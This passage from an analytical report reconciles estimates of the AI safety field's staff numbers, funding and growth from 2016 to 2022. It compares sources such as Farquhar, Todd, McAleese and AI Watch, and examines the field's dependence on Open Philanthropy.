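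### People and full-time equivalents

Leech knew of 37 people working full-time on AI safety in 2020 and found 94 Alignment Forum authors. If the 37 were all among the 94, and the other 57 gave one day a week to the subject, the group amounted to about 48 full-time equivalents. If the 57 gave half their time, it amounted to about 66. An estimate for the same group could therefore be 37, 48, 66 or 94, depending on how part-time work is counted.

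Estimates for OpenAI show a similar gap. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* reported about seven researchers on the company's scalable alignment team in March 2023, while McAleese had estimated 20 full-time safety researchers at OpenAI six months earlier. He based his estimate on the names on OpenAI's safety publications, which can include people who spent only a few weeks on a paper. If seven of the 20 worked on safety full time and the other 13 spent a day a week on it, the total would be 9.6 full-time equivalents. But some safety researchers may have worked outside the scalable alignment team, in which case seven is too low.

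### When money counts

Farquhar's forecast of $9.09 million for 2017 and the $33.75 million that Open Philanthropy awarded to OpenAI and MIRI that year can both be right, because the two grants cover three years. Spread evenly, they come to $11.25 million a year.

The $11.25 million is still more than Farquhar's forecast for the entire field. Replacing OpenAI's $10 million instalment with the $0.45 million he expected its safety researchers to cost reduces the figure to $1.70 million, which is well within his total. Timing accounts for about 70 per cent of the total correction, and the choice of what counts as safety work accounts for the rest.

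### The apparent jump from 2016 to 2019

Farquhar's $6.56 million for 2016 and Todd's $40 million for 2019 don't belong in one series, though together they make spending seem to grow sixfold in three years, or 83 per cent a year. Farquhar counted money when people did the work and included companies. Todd mostly averaged Open Philanthropy's awards and left companies out. McAleese's grant totals also leave out companies and don't track when the work was done.

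The next table adjusts the figures, in millions of dollars, one step at a time to make them more comparable. It assumes that Todd included the OpenAI and CSET grants in full.

| Adjustment | 2016 | 2019 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 40.0 | 6.1 times |
| Remove companies from 2016 | 4.96 | 40.0 | 8.1 times |
| Spread the CSET grant over five years | 4.96 | 32.7 | 6.6 times |
| Remove the OpenAI grant | 4.96 | 22.7 | 4.6 times |
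| Count half of CSET | 4.96 | 17.2 | 3.5 times |
| Count none of CSET | 4.96 | 11.7 | 2.4 times |

Together, the adjustments reduce the apparent rise from $33.4 million to $12.2 million if half of CSET is counted, or to $6.7 million if none is, a reduction of between 63 and 80 per cent. The remaining growth is 51 or 33 per cent a year, respectively.

Only two of these adjustments correct distortions caused by the estimates' methods. Dating the CSET grant properly reduces the rise by $7.3 million. Leaving companies out of 2016 increases it, because Farquhar's figure includes $1.6 million of company spending and Todd's includes none. Removing the OpenAI and CSET grants is a choice about scope. Someone measuring how much donors spent in the hope of reducing AI risk could reasonably keep both grants, and would find growth of 6.6 times.

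The remaining mismatch is in which donors the estimates count. Farquhar's 2016 figure includes roughly $2 million for projects funded by FLI, which got much of that money from Elon Musk. 80,000 Hours left out donors who didn't explicitly give as effective altruists, so Todd probably would not have counted Musk. Removing the $2 million from the 2016 figure would make the growth look faster.

### Guesses and shared sources

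McAleese's count of 363 people was one of the three inputs to Hilton's average, so its closeness to Hilton's total of 400 is not independent confirmation of either figure. If McAleese had found twice as many people, Hilton's unrounded total would have risen from 419 to about 528. The other two inputs differed by a factor of two.

Hilton hoped the mistakes would roughly cancel out, as he would with any quick estimate built from guesses. Mistakes cancel best when they are unrelated, but AI Watch and McAleese's list could easily have missed the same people.

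Several of the other estimates are also connected.

- Wiblin and McAleese both took their figure of about $9 million for 2017 from Farquhar.
- Todd's $40 million and McAleese's grant totals both rely mainly on Open Philanthropy's grant database. Ord may have used it too, and the $50 million for 2020 may be Todd's figure carried forward a year.
- Hilton's 300 came from AI Watch, and it was probably the source of the 300 that Benaich and Hogarth reported. A reader noticed that the introduction to effective altruism containing Todd's 300 also cited AI Watch.
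- The 300 in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* came from a recent post, most likely McAleese's.

A reader in early 2023 could therefore have found the number 300 in five places, all of which seem to go back to two lists, AI Watch and McAleese's. Some figures had even less support. In 2022, someone on LessWrong said the latest totals they had heard for the field were 100 to 200, but they had no good reference and pointed only to the State of AI slide as compatible with that range.

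McAleese's recount isn't fully independent of the field it measures either. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thanks Ryan Kidd of the MATS training programme for data on safety organisations, and lists the programme itself at 20 full-time equivalents. Kidd is a sensible source for such data, but his involvement makes the recount less useful as an outside check.

### Which disagreements are real

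Some of the gaps nearly disappear when the estimates cover the same people in the same year. McAleese's straight line gives 39 technical researchers in 2017, close to Todd's 30, and 54 in 2018, close to the Vox figure of 50. There is no sign that any estimate was copied from another, but the match is only modest support because Todd was relying on memory and nobody knows where the Vox figure came from.

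McAleese's two figures for 2016, 25 and 108, really conflict, and Farquhar's staff numbers from the time confirm the lower one.

The disagreement over 2020 is harder to resolve. Leech knew of 37 full-time people, while the straight-line estimate is 107 technical researchers. Removing the row for independent Alignment Forum authors lowers that estimate to 82, which is still more than twice Leech's count. He may have missed people, and the straight-line estimate may overstate how many people CHAI and DeepMind had by then. Without a staff list from that year, we can't tell which error was larger.

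The funding estimates for 2020 have a similar problem. Todd's components, counted by spending year, total $27.3 million less than the $50 million in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. If Hilton included companies, their spending could account for part of that gap. Filling all of it would take 47 safety researchers at $580,000 each, the highest cost used earlier for the labs, or 91 at Farquhar's $300,000. Hogarth and Benaich found fewer than 50 at the major labs a year later, so company spending probably can't explain the whole gap.

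## Whether capacity grew, held steady or only survived

Capacity means the people, money and organisations available to do AI safety work. If it grew between 2016 and 2021, the same organisations should have had more people at the end of the period than at the start, and new groups should have outlasted their first grant. If it held steady, staff numbers should have stayed flat while budgets rose, because each researcher cost more. If the field only survived, it should have consisted of a few groups that stayed open because one or two donors kept renewing their grants.

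More than one of these descriptions can be true at once. The records mostly show that the field grew, that most of the extra researchers were at companies, and that the non-profits came to depend heavily on a single funder.

### Budgets of the same organisations

An EA Forum author who writes as Larks reviewed the field each December to help donors choose between charities. The first review, *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Evaluation*, appeared in December 2016, and *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* followed a year later. Both compare each organisation's papers with its spending. The table combines their figures, in millions of dollars, with those the organisations later gave for 2020 and 2021.

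| Organisation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.65 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 7.50 | About the same |
| CHAI | Not yet open | No figure | 0.50 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| CSER, all its work | No figure | No figure | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, all its work | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| AI Impacts | No figure | No figure | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

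The 2017 figure for CHAI is Farquhar's forecast, and the one for CSER converts a budget of about £750,000.

The five budgets combined almost tripled, from $3.58 million in 2017 to $10.58 million in 2020, but MIRI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise. Whether the other four grew depends on what CHAI spent in its first full year. If Farquhar's forecast was right, their combined spending rose by 83 per cent. If CHAI spent $2 million, which would fit Wiblin's description of its budget, their combined spending fell slightly, from $3.18 million to $3.08 million.

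MIRI's budget is a poor guide to the size of its research staff. In 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring ten new research staff over the next two years, but by its 2018 fundraiser the research staff had grown by two. In December 2020 it announced that the research it had started in 2017 was disappointing, and most of its engineers left. It still spent about as much in 2021 as in 2020. McAleese counted ten researchers there in 2022, compared with seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Spending had quadrupled while the research team was only a little larger, which roughly fits the view that capacity held steady. Not all of the extra money was for staff, though, since the cost of new offices was one of the biggest unknowns in MIRI's 2018 budget.

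Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong website, also raised pay. Its spending grew from $0.5 million in 2020 to $1.3 million in 2021, partly because it had decided to pay salaries within about 30 per cent of market rates. Budgets alone therefore don't show how much of the growth came from hiring.

AI Impacts comes closer to having only survived. Its spending peaked at $316,000 in 2019, and for most of 2021 it had only one or two people. At the end of that year it had about $340,000, roughly half of what it planned to spend in 2022. Spending at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute fell by about 30 per cent in 2017, when its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended, but by 2021 the institute was spending more than three times as much.

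The record of FHI's spending ends early. Larks put it at £1.1 million in 2016, about $1.38 million at the time, but FHI asked not to be part of the next review. By 2021 FHI had been through a hiring freeze, and Oxford University had apparently barred it from raising money. It also lost its governance team that year, when GovAI became independent. FHI had done almost half of the field's work in 2014, so these setbacks were a real loss to the field, although GovAI continued elsewhere.

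All five organisations in the table were still open in 2021. A table that also included groups that had closed would show less growth, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

### Staff at MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI

The best comparison of technical staff numbers uses the three organisations that appear in both Farquhar's count and McAleese's. DeepMind and OpenAI do not seem to have published yearly figures for their safety teams, so there is no comparable data for 2019 or 2021.

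| Organisation | End of 2016 | September 2022 | McAleese's range for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| DeepMind | 3 to 4 | 20 | 5 to 60 |
| OpenAI | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20 | 5 to 50 |
| Total | About 12 | 50 | 15 to 130 |

The 2016 total uses the top of Farquhar's range for OpenAI, which is also the figure in his spreadsheet. By 2022 the total had quadrupled, growing by about 28 per cent a year. Even if McAleese overestimated all three teams by as much as he thought plausible, there were 15 researchers in 2022, still more than in 2016. Replacing his estimate of 20 for OpenAI with the seven people on its scalable alignment team in early 2023 gives a total of 37, three times the 2016 figure. The two counts use slightly different definitions of a researcher, but the difference would have to be very large to account for all the growth.

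About 35 of the 38 additional researchers were at the two companies, whose combined team grew from about five people to 40. MIRI added three. In 2016, Farquhar had already noticed researchers moving from non-profits to companies. By these figures, the two companies later became the main employers of technical safety researchers among the three organizations.

The comparison for OpenAI depends heavily on the end year, because most of its safety team left in December 2020 and a count in early 2021 would have been much lower than the one in 2022. Without OpenAI, the combined count for MIRI and DeepMind still almost tripled, from 10 or 11 researchers to 30. That increase depends on the DeepMind estimate, for which McAleese gave an especially wide range.

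### The funding gap of 2018

In his post for AI Impacts, Farquhar warned that the grants supporting FHI and the university teams funded by FLI would end in 2018. He didn't think donors should pass up good opportunities to save money for that year, because other funders might appear by then.

Under Farquhar's own spending schedule, the gap would have come slightly later, because FLI's teams had about as much left to spend after 2017 as during it. If they spent all of it in 2018, FLI's contribution would have held level that year and disappeared in 2019. If they spread it over two years, the contribution would have fallen by about half in 2018. Either way, the field stood to lose around $2.2 million a year, about a fifth of the $10.5 million he forecast for 2017.

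*Timeline of AI safety* records other sources of funding in 2017: Tallinn (through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative), the Long-Term Future Fund, and cryptocurrency holders, who made a wave of gifts to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI that year was worth $1.25 million a year, more than half of what FLI's teams were about to lose. The Long-Term Future Fund helped little at first. According to Larks, by December 2017 it had made one fairly small AI safety grant and still held the other 96 per cent of its money.

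But most of this money went to different people. A grant to MIRI didn't help a university team whose FLI money had run out, so the field's total funding could hold steady while many of the original projects ended.

Some recipients of FLI money certainly carried on. AI Impacts had an FLI grant in 2016, and its budget rose from about $60,000 in 2017 to a peak in 2019. FLI also supported a paper by Jacob Steinhardt, who by 2022 led a university group that McAleese estimated had eight researchers. Paul Christiano, whom FLI had partly funded, was working at OpenAI by the end of 2016. Farquhar had thought that people trained on FLI projects might join larger centres when their grants ended, in which case a project could close without the field losing anyone.

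Nobody seems to have traced the other couple of dozen university projects. In late 2017, Larks had the impression that a lot more academics were working on AI safety, but found it hard to say how much of this was due to FLI. By then, about 95 papers had addressed the problems set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities. That suggests academic interest didn't depend only on FLI's grants, though some of those papers might have appeared anyway.

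The closest thing to yearly data on people leaving comes from AI Watch, where Rice tabulates the positions that started and ended each year.

| Year | Positions started | Positions ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 627 | 218 | 409 |
| 2017 | 689 | 273 | 416 |
| 2018 | 841 | 388 | 453 |
| 2019 | 872 | 316 | 556 |
| 2020 | 876 | 308 | 568 |
| 2021 | 931 | 310 | 621 |

The number of positions ending rose by 42 per cent in 2018 and then fell back, which is consistent with a funding gap. New positions also rose that year, by 22 per cent, so the table contains no evidence that the field shrank.

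The table probably covers much more than AI safety. AI Watch lists 155 organisations. The 25 largest have 1,737 people in total, and none of the others has more than 17, so the lists can't contain more than about 3,950 names. The database has 9,061 positions, so either people held more than two positions at each organisation on average, or the total includes jobs in other fields. The second is more likely because AI Watch shares its database with a sister site, Org Watch, that covers positions outside AI safety. The 2018 peak could therefore come from a charity unrelated to AI. The missing end dates also inflate the difference column, so it can't be used to measure the field's growth.

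### What would have remained without Open Philanthropy

By McAleese's totals, Open Philanthropy directly gave $290 million of the roughly $319 million that the three main funds had granted by the end of 2022. Including the half of the Long-Term Future Fund's $5.7 million that Open Philanthropy provided, its share was 92 per cent.

Excluding OpenAI and CSET hardly affects this result, though it greatly changes the field's apparent growth. Open Philanthropy added about $50 million in 2021 to its original $55 million for CSET, bringing the total for the two organisations to around $135 million. The table assumes that McAleese counted all of it. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

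| What the total includes | Total | From Open Philanthropy | Share | Left without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three funds | 319 | 293 | 92 per cent | 26 |
| Three funds, without OpenAI and CSET | 184 | 158 | 86 per cent | 26 |
| Three funds and the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 | 363 | 293 | 81 per cent | 70 |

The remaining $26 million, from other funders, averages $4.3 million a year from 2017 to 2022. The field spent $4.96 million outside companies in 2016, so on these records the other funders alone would not have kept it at even that size. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the total leaves out smaller donors and what Tallinn gave before 2019, and some people would probably have given more if Open Philanthropy had given nothing.

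MIRI is an example of how that might have worked. Open Philanthropy said it planned to fund roughly half of MIRI's budget, which Larks compared to matching outside donations one for one. Its share was higher at first, as the 2017 grant of $1.25 million a year was equal to about two thirds of MIRI's spending that year. In 2019, when the last year of that grant overlapped with the first year of the next, the two grants provided about $2.6 million, or 54 per cent of the $4.8 million MIRI had budgeted. Without them, MIRI would have had to shrink or find other donors, but it would not necessarily have closed.

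By the end of 2021 it was in a much safer position. It had around $30 million in cash and pledges, enough for five years at its planned rate of spending, and the year's two large cryptocurrency gifts equaled about two thirds of that total. CHAI had about $11 million in reserve, enough for six years of its planned spending. But Open Philanthropy had awarded it a grant of almost exactly that size during the year, so most of the reserve probably came from one donor. CHAI's first $5 million had come from several funders, including the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity.

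CSER's grants ran out in 2019, and it found the new funding it needed to stay open. By 2021, its next set of grants was due to start ending within months, with the last finishing in 2024. This clearly fits the reading that capacity only survived, although CSER's spending grew in the meantime.

The field also depended on particular people. At the end of 2017, Nick Beckstead managed the Long-Term Future Fund while working for Open Philanthropy. Larks thought Beckstead was probably the most important funder of AI safety work and admired his judgement, but worried about the field's health depending on one person. When the same person is in charge of two funds, an applicant rejected by one has less of a second chance at the other.

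DeepMind's safety team was not exposed to this because Google paid for it. OpenAI's team was mostly in the same position after its grant ended in 2020. The researchers who account for most of the growth in the staff table would therefore have kept their jobs if Open Philanthropy had stopped giving in 2021, but a large part of the non-profit field would have struggled.

### New people and people who moved

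Three of the best-known new groups of 2021 had founders who already worked in the field. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, and Buck Shlegeris, one of the three founders of Redwood Research, had worked at MIRI.

If eight of a company's 12 safety researchers leave to start a new company, which then hires four newcomers, the old company has four researchers and the new one has 12. The field has grown by four, from 12 to 16, but a list of organisations by founding year would show it growing by 12. McAleese's constant-staffing model has this flaw, because it keeps OpenAI at 15 researchers in every year and adds Anthropic's 40.

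AI Watch can be used to estimate how many people moved. Rice lists 199 people under more than one organisation, including Christiano, who appears under ten. In the 2024 lists, 18 people at the three new groups also appear under OpenAI or MIRI. Ten of them are at Anthropic, including Chris Olah. An automatic search for repeated names would miss him because the database lists him under OpenAI as Christopher Olah.

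McAleese estimated that the three groups had 29 technical researchers in 2022. If all 18 were researchers who had moved by then, the other 11 were new to the field or came from somewhere else. The true number of newcomers was probably higher, because the 18 include people such as Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who was not a safety researcher at either OpenAI or Redwood. But AI Watch doesn't record everyone's previous jobs, so the 18 may leave out some researchers who moved. A reasonable guess is that about half of the 29 had been in the field before.

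Researchers often moved between organisations in governance too. When GovAI left FHI in 2021, its founder, Allan Dafoe, went to DeepMind. Counting GovAI as a new group that year would add an organisation but not necessarily any researchers. Some groups never had their own staff in the usual sense. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists about ten people under Truthful AI but only one research project. A 2021 paper, also called *Truthful AI*, had authors from FHI and OpenAI, so the ten probably already had jobs elsewhere.

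The new organisations are still some evidence of growth. OpenAI rebuilt its safety team after the departures, and in September 2022 McAleese estimated that it had 20 researchers and Anthropic had 15. OpenAI's team would have stayed small if people had only moved from there to Anthropic.

New groups founded before 2021 are a better test of whether the field could sustain itself, because they had time to spend their first funding. Ought, founded in 2018, spent $1.2 million in 2020 and $1.4 million in 2021, and had almost two years of planned spending in reserve. CHAI and CSET both won large new grants. A much smaller independent project, on how to point an AI system at objects in the world, continued from 2019 into 2022 with about two full-time equivalents. These cases support the view that capacity grew, although CHAI and CSET both got their renewals from Open Philanthropy.

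### Growth compared with AI research

The AI safety field can grow and still fall behind the development of AI. According to provisional data from AI Impacts, equity deals with AI start-ups totalled about $5 billion in 2016 and were growing by around 50 per cent a year. Spending on AI safety outside companies that year was about 0.1 per cent of that total.

If the deals kept growing at that rate, they reached about $16.9 billion in 2019. Whether the field kept pace with them again depends on how much of CSET's spending is counted. If half is counted, the field's total in 2019 was $17.2 million, still about $1 for every $1,000 of deals. The ratio fell by 30 per cent if none is counted, and rose by more than a third if all of it is. Money for start-ups is also only a rough measure of spending on AI research, since it leaves out what Google and other large companies spent.

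Comparisons of staff are less favourable. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought research on AI capabilities was growing by perhaps 30 to 40 per cent a year, faster than McAleese's figure of 21 per cent for technical safety researchers. The commenter also pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. But most of that hiring came after 2021, and it must have included many people who did no research.

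The commenter also cited an estimate that the number of machine-learning papers doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, output would have grown by a factor of 5.7 between 2016 and 2021. McAleese's straight-line estimate of the number of technical safety researchers grows almost as much over the same period, by a factor of 5.4. Staff numbers at the three organisations in the staff table grew more slowly. They had risen about fourfold by September 2022, when the number of papers would have been seven times its level at the end of 2016.

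By contrast, ETO's publication counts show safety's share of AI research nearly doubling between 2017 and 2022. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI research itself grew. By ETO's count, safety papers increased 4.2-fold in those five years, while AI papers of all kinds increased 2.2-fold. If AI papers had doubled every two years, they would have increased 5.7-fold, and safety's share would have fallen.
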